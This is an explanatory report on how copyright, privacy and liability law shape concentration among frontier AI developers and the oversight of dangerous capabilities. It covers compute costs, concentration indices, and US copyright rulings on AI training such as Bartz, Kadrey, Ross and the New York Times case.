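# How copyright, privacy and liability law affect AI market concentration and the oversight of dangerous capabilities

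## The three bodies of law and the claim that links them to AI safety

Copyright law, data protection law and liability law predate today's artificial intelligence (AI). They reward authors, protect personal data and compensate people who suffer harm, but legislators did not write them to make AI safe. All three also add to the cost of building and selling an AI model, and if only rich companies can afford that cost, it will change which companies stay in the business. That could affect safety as well as prices, because three companies able to build the most capable models may be easier to police than thirty, or harder.

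A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A developer is an organization that trains a model, which excludes companies that only build products on someone else's model. Dangerous capabilities are skills such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Oversight is the ability of governments, outside evaluators and the public to learn of such capabilities and act on them.

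### What each body of law does

Copyright gives the author of a book, song, photograph or program the exclusive right to copy it for decades, so that authors can earn money from work that others could reproduce for almost nothing. A developer copies when it downloads text for a training set and again when it processes that text in training, so copyright matters mostly at those two stages. It also applies if the model reproduces a protected passage for a customer. In the United States the main defense is fair use, which permits some copying without permission. Courts decide whether it applies by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. A developer that loses may owe statutory damages, which an owner can claim without proving any loss. US law sets these damages per infringed work, so the total can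 be very large when a training set contains millions of works. Some other places, including the EU and Japan, have a text and data mining exception, which allows copying for automated analysis without a license. In the EU, commercial developers lose that exception for any work whose owner has objected.

Data protection law governs the use of data about identifiable people. The best-known example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It binds any organization that decides why and how to process such data, including organizations abroad that offer services to people in the EU. Personal data appear in scraped web pages, training sets, users' chats and models' answers, so the GDPR can apply at every stage of a model's development and use. Its purpose limitation rule restricts an organization to the purpose for which it collected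 the data. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) points out that regulators could use such rules against a platform that trains a model on data it gathered for something else, though the platform could answer that training improves its service. The United States has no general federal equivalent, but in 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, its consumer protection agency, barred Amazon from training the algorithms of its Alexa voice assistant on improperly obtained children's data.

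Liability law determines who pays when someone is hurt. It compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful. Under ordinary negligence rules, the victim must prove carelessness. Under product liability, the maker of a defective product often has to pay without such proof. These rules apply when a model is released and used, because nobody can sue over an injury that has not happened. The liable party could be the developer, the company that built a product on the model, or the business that used the product, and it is often unclear which. Vipra and Korinek describe a case in which a nurse did not override an algorithm and a patient died. An arbitrator found that hospital policy had pressured the nurse to follow the algorithm, so the employer had to pay. A court can also collect only what a defendant has. A firm with too few assets to pay the damages is called judgment-proof.

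### What it takes to build a frontier model

The largest expense is computing power, or compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives OpenAI's own figures in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's chips drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. In 2025, about half of that capacity went to research and training and half to serving users. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both rent most of their compute. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

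Developers also need data and people. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) notes that Google and Meta train on material from their own platforms, such as YouTube and Instagram. Data that a firm collects from its own users are called first-party data. A newcomer without a platform has to scrape or buy data, and by 2024 about 79% of US news sites were blocking OpenAI's web crawlers. Experienced researchers are also scarce and prefer employers with a lot of compute, so an entrant usually has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders.

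The capital this requires has grown very quickly. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek cited an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, then the best model available. Mowshowitz (2026), analyzing the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised, of which $131 billion is still on hand, and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. Williams (2026) observes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that the company would need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup that spending. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion.

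Most of the cost of training is fixed, meaning it does not grow with a firm's sales. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while a developer with one million customers has to recover $1,000. Economists call a cost or obstacle that keeps new firms out of a market a barrier to entry, and the cost of training was already a large one even without legal costs.

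### The market in late 2026

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US competition agencies now treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

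The following worked example uses Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
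| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

The squares add up to about 2,200, which is what a market of four or five equal-sized firms would score. That is probably too high for the whole market, because the calculation leaves out every other developer, including all the Chinese ones. The inputs are also rough. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

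Whether the market counts as highly concentrated depends on what one measures. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how much customers use each provider's models and gets an index near 1,150, well under the 1,800 line. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gets 2,086 for early 2026 and calls the market "moderately concentrated", but only because it uses a 2,500 threshold that the agencies have since lowered.

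Market concentration has fallen since 2023, though its level is much less clear. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, the concentration index falls by more than half over three years, from 4,558, as OpenAI's share drops from 65% to 34%. Korinek and Vipra also revised their account. Their 2023 version described one company with a large technical lead, but by November 2024 they counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. One of these, Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), had gone from founding to a top-three model in 17 months, which suggests that the barrier to entry was mostly money and that someone with enough of it could overcome it. The OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Only 8 of them offered the best performance available at some price, up from 2 three years earlier, and the OECD still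 calls the market "highly oligopolistic".

Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by four months on average, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months by October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the overall lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. The private tests may be more reliable, since developers cannot train on questions they have never seen.

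The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar cyber skills become available without the same safeguards. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and users can remove its guardrails. A regulator who closely watches five companies is therefore watching where a dangerous capability is likely to appear first. But within a year, on any of these estimates, the number of people who have that capability may not depend on how many companies are at the frontier.

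### Three markets that are easy to confuse

"The AI market" can mean at least three things. The narrowest is frontier training, where a handful of developers spend tens of billions. The second is smaller models, which cost far less and which many organizations can build. The third is applications, such as tools for drafting contracts or summarizing patient records, whose makers mostly rent or download a model that someone else trained. Some cases fall between these categories, such as a firm that fine-tunes an existing model by training it further on specialized data.

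Vipra and Korinek predicted in 2023 that the frontier would stay concentrated while competition behind it would be intense. The second prediction has held up well. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which tracks downloads of open models, finds that the share going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half. Competition in applications faces different obstacles. The OECD lists network effects, customers who find it hard to switch, and bundling with products people already use.

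A legal cost that barely affects firms in one of these markets can drive firms out of another. Suppose that licensing a good collection of text costs $1 billion. For a developer that spends $50 billion a year on compute, this is a 2% increase, but a startup that planned to train a small model for $5 million would have to give up. Someone who looked at "AI companies" as a whole would correctly report that copyright had driven firms out, even though the number of frontier developers had not changed. Evidence about apps or websites likewise does not show how a law affects the companies that train frontier models.

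Firms also move between these markets. *Polyphonic AI Regulation*, a law review article by Lim, recounts how the Chinese company 01.AI stopped developing its own models and began customizing those of its competitor DeepSeek. Competition caused that shift, but a legal burden could cause the same one, and a count of surviving companies would not show it because 01.AI stayed in business.

### The claim, link by link

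The claim that these laws affect AI safety through the market has two links. The market link is that the law changes who can build frontier models. The oversight link is that the number and kind of builders affect how well anyone can oversee dangerous capabilities. Kind matters as much as number in both links. For example, a law might leave eight developers in place but shift the work from startups to large technology companies, from open-weight to closed models, or from one country to another.

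Both links are initially plausible. The costs of legal compliance are largely fixed, so they tend to weigh more on small firms. Vipra and Korinek report the argument that a few developers are easier to monitor than many, but they also describe the danger that a few very rich developers will capture their regulators and use their profits to build more powerful models sooner. Even someone who is sure that market structure affects oversight may therefore not know whether concentration helps or harms it.

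Law can also affect oversight directly, without changing the number of developers. A lawsuit can force a developer to hand over internal documents, and the threat of damages can lead it to test a model more thoroughly before release.

The two links need separate tests because either can hold while the other fails. If licensing costs pushed two of eight frontier developers out of the market, the market link would hold. But oversight would not improve if the remaining six disclosed no more than before and admitted no more outside evaluators. It is also possible that regulators could monitor four developers better than eight, but that chips and capital alone determine how many there are. The oversight link would then hold, but copyright law would have no effect on the number of developers. Someone who gives each link a 50% chance and thinks the two are independent should give the whole chain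 a 25% chance.

The tests also require different evidence. Testing the market link requires knowing who entered the market, who left, what they paid and what would have happened without the law. Testing the oversight link requires facts about inspections, disclosures and the dangerous capabilities that outsiders caught or missed. These facts are much harder to get. The direct route can complicate the result further, because a law that leaves fewer developers to watch might also give them a reason to keep quiet about what their models can do.

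## How a legal duty can favor large firms

A law can impose the same duty on every developer and still hurt some far more than others. Suppose a statute required anyone who trains a general-purpose model to trace the source of all its training data and pay for an audit, and that this cost $200 million a year regardless of the developer's size. A firm with $30 billion in annual revenue would spend about 0.7% of it on compliance. A startup that had raised $100 million would run out of money in six months.

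If anything, this example understates the size of large AI firms. In *An update on AI's most important number*, the analysts You and Bye (2026) put OpenAI's revenue in August 2026 at an annual rate of over $40 billion and cite a report of $65 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic's rate was about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

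### Fixed costs, royalties, fines and exemptions

If the legislature replaced the $200 million duty with a royalty of 3% of revenue, the large firm would pay $900 million a year and a startup with $2 million in revenue would pay $60,000. Both would pay the same share of revenue, so the royalty would give neither an advantage over the other. The large firm would much prefer the fixed duty, which would save it $700 million a year and drive some of its rivals out of the market. Vipra and Korinek list lobbying for favorable rules among the ways established firms could keep others out.

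Even at the same rate, a royalty on revenue takes a larger share of gross profit from firms with lower margins. Epoch AI cites a gross margin of 40% for Anthropic in 2025, so 40 cents of each dollar of revenue remained after the cost of serving customers. A 3% royalty would take 7.5% of that remainder, but it would take 30% of the remainder at a firm with a 10% margin, such as a newcomer that has cut its prices to win customers. If the license has a minimum payment, it is a fixed cost for any firm small enough to owe only the minimum.

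A textbook model of competition gives a rough idea of how fixed costs affect the number of firms. It assumes that identical firms sell the same product, that each chooses how much to sell, and that new firms enter until the next one would lose money. With a simple straight-line demand curve, the result is

n + 1 = K / √F

where n is the number of firms, F is the fixed cost each of them must pay, and K reflects the size of the market. If F is $10 billion, an extra $200 million lowers n + 1 by about 1%. If F is $200 million, the same duty doubles it and lowers n + 1 by 29%, which would take a market from nine firms to six. And if nine firms can just cover a fixed cost of $5 million each, the duty leaves a market too small to support even one. A 3% royalty lowers n + 1 by about 1.5% in all three cases, as long as serving customers costs next to nothing. Real developers are not identical and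 neither are their products, so these numbers are only illustrations. But the model does show what to look for, which is the size of a legal cost relative to the other fixed costs in the same market.

A maximum fine set as a percentage of turnover rises with a firm's size, much as a royalty does, but adding a flat alternative can make the maximum proportionally larger for small firms. For the gravest violations, the GDPR's maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The flat amount is higher for any firm with turnover below €500 million. A firm with turnover of €10 million could therefore owe up to twice its annual revenue, while the largest firms could owe at most 4%. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets limits of €35 million or 7% for its gravest violations, but the lower one applies to small and medium-sized firms. The same small firm could then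 owe at most €700,000. Regulators usually fine much less than the maximum, but an investor in a small firm still has to consider the worst case.

A legislature can also exempt small firms, which gives them an advantage over larger ones. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the GDPR as enacted exempts many organizations with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping. But if the hypothetical $200 million duty began at $500 million in revenue, a firm that grew from $499 million to $501 million would suddenly owe 40% of its revenue. A firm near the threshold might stop growing or sell itself to a larger firm that already pays for compliance. Phasing the duty in as revenue rises would avoid this. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a model can do, since a well-funded laboratory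 may train a very capable model before it sells anything.

Some legal costs do not grow with a company's revenue or headcount. Statutory damages for copyright infringement depend on the number of works, so two developers that copied the same million books face the same range of damages per book, even if one has a billion users and the other has none. For a developer training a general-purpose model on a large collection of text, these potential damages work much like a fixed cost.

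### Inputs that rivals cannot get

A firm with enough money could comply in every example so far, but a law can also make an input unavailable at any price. If a legislature banned the scraping of personal data but let each platform train on its own users' posts, posts that any developer could once use would be available only to the platforms that hold them. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

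Vipra and Korinek thought in 2023 that large technology companies already had this advantage in first-party data, such as emails and photos. They expected the need for such data to push developers into mergers or close partnerships with those companies. They also noted that a developer short of data can generate synthetic data with a model, but this takes more computing power, so the developer has to spend more on chips.

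Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, dispute that data keeps new firms out of the market. They point to an active market in open and commercial datasets, and note that an owner can sell the same dataset to many developers. They argue that having the right data for a task matters more than having a lot of it, and that firms with better algorithms have repeatedly beaten firms with more data. They therefore see data as a capital cost like any other. They would call an entry cost a barrier only if consumers would be better off under the government policy used to remove it.

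Their account of the market is reasonable, but much of it depends on the law staying as it is. They list scraping the web and licensing copyrighted works among the ways a newcomer can get data. A court or legislature could block scraping and make licenses far more expensive. They seem to agree, since they warn that treating users' data as property, along the lines of the GDPR, would make data scarcer and create new cost barriers. So a person could accept their whole argument against antitrust intervention and still expect a strict data law to favor incumbents.

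A compulsory license avoids the problem because the owner cannot refuse and everyone pays the same rate. US copyright law has one for songs. Once a songwriter has released a recording of a song, anyone else may record it by paying a set amount per copy, so the cost grows with sales. A large record company cannot buy the exclusive right to record it.

### Legal risk and investors

A law can deter entry before anyone has paid anything under it. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a startup needs $100 million and investors see a one in four chance that it will succeed and make their stake worth $500 million. The stake's expected value is $125 million, so they invest. If there is also a one in four chance that a court will declare the startup's training unlawful and put it out of business, the expected value drops to about $94 million and they don't invest. A large firm that faces the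 same odds of a $200 million judgment expects to lose $50 million, and can stay in business even if it loses the case.

Abbott and Marar write that capital requirements do not keep firms out when capital markets work well and uncertainty is not high. But whether training on copyrighted work is lawful has been very uncertain, so their argument allows that capital requirements could keep firms out of AI.

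Investors in frontier companies, however, have tolerated the legal risk. Anthropic's prospectus includes nearly 100 pages of risk factors. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the company defends its use of training data in the prospectus but warns investors that it could be liable for copyright infringement. Investors already knew about this risk, yet *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had raised $65 billion in a single round in late May. The effect on startups is harder to judge, because startups that never get funded don't file prospectuses, and investors may have had reasons other than fear of a lawsuit for turning them down.

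A strict but clear rule can also be easier on small firms than a lenient but vague one. A startup can budget for a known 3% royalty but not for a small chance of ruin, and it is less able than a large firm to pay for years of litigation to find out what the law is.

### Data collected before a rule

A ban on scraping would apply equally to all developers, but one that had already downloaded the public web would have data that a later entrant could no longer scrape. Even if the law made the earlier developer delete that data, it would probably keep the models it had trained on it and could use them to generate or filter new training data.

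The economist George Stigler defined a barrier to entry more narrowly than most, as a cost that a newcomer has to bear and established firms do not. By that definition, a head start in data collection is a barrier but the $200 million audit is not, since everyone pays for the audit. Vipra and Korinek describe the same problem for scarce inputs in general, where latecomers may find that the best supplies are gone or that the price has risen.

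The advantage of collecting data early fades with time. An archive from 2024 contains nothing about a programming library released in 2026, and a developer that wants current material has to obtain it under the current rules. A rule that governs only new collection favors early collectors, but one that penalizes past collection can hurt them, because a developer that copied early has had more time to break the law. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* that Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over its past copying of books. Regulators also sometimes order a company to delete models as well as data.

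A proportional rule can still favor firms that already have all the data they need. Those firms would pay nothing under a 3% charge on purchases of new data. A 3% royalty on revenue from any model trained on the protected works would apply to them too, regardless of when they copied the works.

### What happens to measured concentration

Another invented market shows how these mechanisms could affect the concentration index. Four firms each have 20% of sales, and twenty small firms each have 1%. The HHI is 4 × 20² + 20 × 1², or 1,620. A fixed legal duty then drives out all the small firms, and the four large firms split their customers equally. Each now has 25% of sales, so the HHI is 4 × 25², or 2,500. It has risen from below 1,800, the US agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market, to well above it.

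The twenty small firms contributed only 20 of the original 1,620 points. Nearly all of the increase comes from the larger shares of the four firms that stayed. The increase would be larger if the customers had not spread evenly among those four. If all of them had moved to one firm, that firm would have 40% of the market and the index would be 2,800.

The index can also change very little when many firms leave. If only ten of the twenty exited the market and the other ten picked up their customers, the HHI would rise from 1,620 to 1,640, although ten of the 24 developers would be gone. This is important for oversight, where the number of organizations to inspect may matter more than their market shares.

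With real data, it is also hard to decide what counts as one firm. Abbott and Marar put shares of chatbot use in December 2025 at 61.3% for ChatGPT, 14.6% for Google's Gemini and 12.6% for Microsoft's Copilot. Those three shares alone give an HHI of about 4,130. But Copilot was built on OpenAI's models, and counting it together with ChatGPT raises the HHI to about 5,670. Both figures are far above other analysts' estimates, which used different measures. Anyone claiming that a law raised concentration by a few hundred points would need to use the same measure before and after.

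### Why Vipra and Korinek expected few suppliers

The market might have few suppliers even without these laws. In September 2023, when OpenAI had a clear lead, Vipra and Korinek argued that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, meaning a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two or more. One reason was that training is a fixed cost and, they assumed, each use of the finished model is cheap. A developer can also spread the cost of training across many industries, because the same model can plan a holiday or find errors in code. Training several models to do the same work duplicates that cost, so a single developer would be most efficient if production were the only concern.

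Vipra and Korinek expected network effects, in which a product improves as more people use it, to be fairly minor. They put more weight on secrecy, because OpenAI and Google had stopped publishing the size and design of their best models, and on the advantage of being first. They relied on earlier research by Suarez and Lanzolla, who found that a first mover's advantage depends on how fast the technology and the market change. Vipra and Korinek judged that the market would grow quickly and the technology would advance more slowly, so a leader could stay ahead, but only by spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution.

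OpenAI spent heavily but still lost the lead in revenue. You and Bye report that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then overtook OpenAI's in 2026. They suggest that coding agents reached a critical level of ability in late 2025, the kind of technical jump that can undo a first mover's advantage.

The assumption that AI models are cheap to run also looks weaker now. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion serving customers in 2025, or 60% of its $4.5 billion revenue. Because this cost grows with sales, a very large firm has less of an advantage over one half its size than it would if running the models cost almost nothing.

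Their prediction about capital has been much more accurate. In 2023 they cited a report that Microsoft had spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI. They thought such sums would not deter entry for long, but that larger models would create a serious barrier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center now costs $38 billion up front. It also puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. So the frontier has few suppliers, though it has not become a monopoly, and the cost of computing explains much of that independently of the law.

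### Legal costs beside computing costs

Debates about whether a legal duty will entrench the largest developers often leave out how much those developers already spend. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023. Josh You (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than the $8.945 billion reported for the whole first half of the year in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, the hypothetical $200 million duty equals less than two days of this spending, and the $1.5 billion settlement equals about two weeks.

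These totals include the cost of serving customers, which a firm doesn't have until it launches a product. Spending on research and training is therefore a better measure of the cost of entry. No exact split for 2026 is public, but if Anthropic devotes half of its compute to research and training, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did in 2025, the duty would add about 1% to its research and training bill. Older figures that allow a comparison across firms come from Epoch AI for OpenAI and Anthropic, and from Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&amp;D compute spending*, for two smaller Chinese developers.

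| Developer | Twelve months covered | Compute for research and training | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 (projected) | $9 billion | 2% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | 5% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 93% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 142% |

Z.ai and MiniMax are established companies that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, yet the duty would roughly double one company's research costs and more than double the other's. The Z.ai figure covers only compute bought from outside suppliers, so the true increase would be somewhat smaller. A Western legal duty might not apply to either company.

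The comparison depends heavily on what counts as the cost of a model. Denain and Wu estimate that of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The duty is 4% of the first figure and 40% of the second. The first figure is the right one for a firm at the frontier, because getting there takes years of failed experiments. A follower can skip some of that expense by learning from the leaders which ideas work, so the same duty is a larger share of its costs. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this saving in how the two Chinese firms divided their budgets and found them at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. Their sample of three companies is too small to settle much.

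Followers also have trouble earning the money back. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023. If prices follow costs, a developer that matches last year's best model can charge only a small fraction of what the leaders charged for it. There is no reason to expect the cost of an audit or a lawsuit to fall nearly as fast.

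Legal costs can be significant relative to profit, even for the leading firms. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term compute. The settlement would have wiped out the second quarter's profit. But Anthropic's cash reserves could absorb it many times over, and a cost of this size is unlikely to make the company stop training frontier models.

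The companies most at risk are those with hundreds of millions of dollars. The $200 million duty would have cost AI21 Labs 62% of the total it had raised by March 2024, Cohere 46% and Mistral AI 36%, but Anthropic only 4% of its $5 billion, based on funding totals listed by Abbott and Marar. Some of today's frontier developers were once this small. In 2023 the duty would have equaled nearly half of what Anthropic spent on compute. A legal cost that barely matters to today's leading developers could therefore still leave fewer leading developers later, by stopping a smaller company from growing into one.

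## Copyright lawsuits over training and which developers survive them

Ross Intelligence, a startup that built a legal research tool, is probably the best-known AI company to have closed during a copyright suit. Thomson Reuters sued it in 2020 for training on content from its research service, Westlaw. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Ross shut down its service in 2021, citing the cost of the suit, and lost in an appeals court in 2026. Anthropic lost part of a copyright case in 2025, agreed to pay $1.5 billion and kept growing.

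ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) counted 97 suits by late March 2026. Whether these suits reduce the number of developers depends partly on what judges allow and partly on which developers can afford to wait for a ruling.

### The four factors

Fair use is a defense, which the developer has to prove. Judges weigh the four factors together, so a developer can lose on one or two and still win the case.

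The first fair use factor is the purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. In 2015 a federal appeals court let Google scan whole libraries to build a search tool, because people use it to find books, not to read them. The second factor is the nature of the work. Novels get more protection than news reports, since nobody can own facts. The third is how much the defendant copied. Developers nearly always copy entire works, but judges can accept that if the new purpose requires it. The fourth is the effect on the market for the original, which could suffer if a chatbot repeats an article to someone who would otherwise have paid to read it.

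According to Ohio State University Libraries, the first and fourth fair use factors played a large role in all three leading rulings on AI training. Judges have disagreed most about the fourth.

### Two California rulings in one week

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries, and had also bought print books in bulk, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on the books was fair use because it was highly transformative. The authors had not alleged that Anthropic's model, Claude, gave users copies of their work. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because it only replaced a paper copy with a digital one, but that building a permanent general-purpose library out of pirated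 copies was not. Under this ruling, Anthropic would have owed nothing for training on copies it had paid for.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors whose books Meta had taken from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. But he wrote that training on protected books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model that can produce endless competing books could depress sales of the originals even if it never repeats a sentence from them. The authors lost because they had offered hardly any evidence for this theory, called market dilution. The law professor Contreras (2026) attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering" and notes that a trial on other issues is still to come.

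Alsup had rejected a similar argument. He reasoned that teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competing books, and that copyright does not protect authors from that competition. Chhabria thought the comparison failed because one person with a model can produce far more text than a classroom of good writers.

A small developer would be much better off under Alsup's approach. If buying and scanning a used book cost $20 (an invented figure), a newcomer could lawfully acquire 482,000 books, the number in the Anthropic settlement, for under $10 million. Under Chhabria's approach, the developer would also need economists to show that its model does not hurt sales, and it would need them again whenever a better-prepared group of authors sued.

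### What the appeals court decided in Ross

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on copying for AI training, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Writing for the court, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judicial opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarizes. Ross wanted a system that would answer plain-language questions with relevant passages from about ten million public opinions. The law firm Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) reports that Ross first asked for a license to Westlaw's content and Thomson Reuters refused. Ross then paid a contractor for about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages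 graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's staff based thousands of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passages were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to them. Ross's system therefore learned from the Westlaw editors' choices, although its users saw only the text of public opinions.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left fair use to a jury in 2023. He later withdrew that decision and ruled for Thomson Reuters (Bibas, 2025), finding that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes so plainly that no reasonable juror could disagree. The Third Circuit affirmed. Ross argued that training was a different purpose from showing headnotes to lawyers. The court replied that both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, and called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". According to Brinsa, only the second fair use factor favored Ross, and only slightly. Ross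 could have written its own questions from the ten million free opinions it had, but it used the headnotes because that was quicker, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying".

The holding is narrow. Ross's system did not generate text, and Ross sold it as a replacement for the service it had copied from, with advertisements comparing the two. The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in New York or California, where most of the large AI cases are.

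The reasoning could apply more widely, because the court treated training as one step in building a product and considered the product's purpose. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) takes this view on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. On that view, the headnotes had little or no protection, and the court should never have reached the question of fair use.

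If other courts adopt the Third Circuit's test, it will probably hurt specialized developers more than general-purpose ones. A startup that trains a legal tool on legal summaries, or a music generator on songs, has one product, which is likely to serve the same purpose as its training material. A company like OpenAI can argue that its models write code, translate letters and plan holidays, so no single work shares their purpose. According to law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI trends for 2026 copyright litigation* (2026), judges are converging on the view that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but a specialized startup could not rely on that consensus.

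### The New York Times case

The largest pending test is the litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and in April 2025 about a dozen similar cases were before one judge, Sidney Stein, in Manhattan. In September 2026, both sides asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. The question was still open on November 11, days after Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Axios expects a ruling within months and says a trial is possible in 2027 (*Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*).

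OpenAI relies on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The Times answers that the authors in those cases never showed that a model's output competed with their books, whereas ChatGPT gives people news they would otherwise get from the Times. It also argues that Judge Stein must follow the Supreme Court and the federal appeals court in New York, not two trial judges in California.

OpenAI's main evidence that ordinary users seldom get copied articles comes from 20 million user chats. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that the company's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in them, or about one in 830,000. This is strong evidence, though it comes from one side's expert. But OpenAI says it has more than a billion weekly users, so even one chat each at that rate would produce about 1,200 such outputs a week. The count also misses summaries, which can replace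 an article without repeating it.

Stein could rule separately on training and on the chatbot's use of web pages it looks up while answering. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) notes that the publishers object to both. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, describes a brief in which the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argues that training was probably fair use but that reproducing fetched pages in answers probably is not. Such a ruling would let OpenAI keep its models but require it to change or pay for one feature. The Times has asked for much more, including the destruction of models trained on its articles. A developer with enough chips could train a replacement without those articles, but a smaller one might not be able to afford a second training run.

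People who worry about powerful technology companies are on both sides. The image and video developers Midjourney and Runway support OpenAI, a far larger company. Both are defendants in other copyright suits, so they have their own reasons to want a broad ruling. The startup group Engine and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures also support OpenAI. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz support the publishers.

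### What a loss can cost

US law sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Judges and juries choose the amount within those limits. The table applies the limits to the works in three cases, treating every headnote and news article as a separate work.

| Case | Works | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
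| Ross | 2,243 | $1.7 million | $67 million | $336 million |
| Bartz | about 482,000 | $362 million | $14.5 billion | $72.3 billion |
| News publishers v. OpenAI | 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $324 billion | $1.6 trillion |

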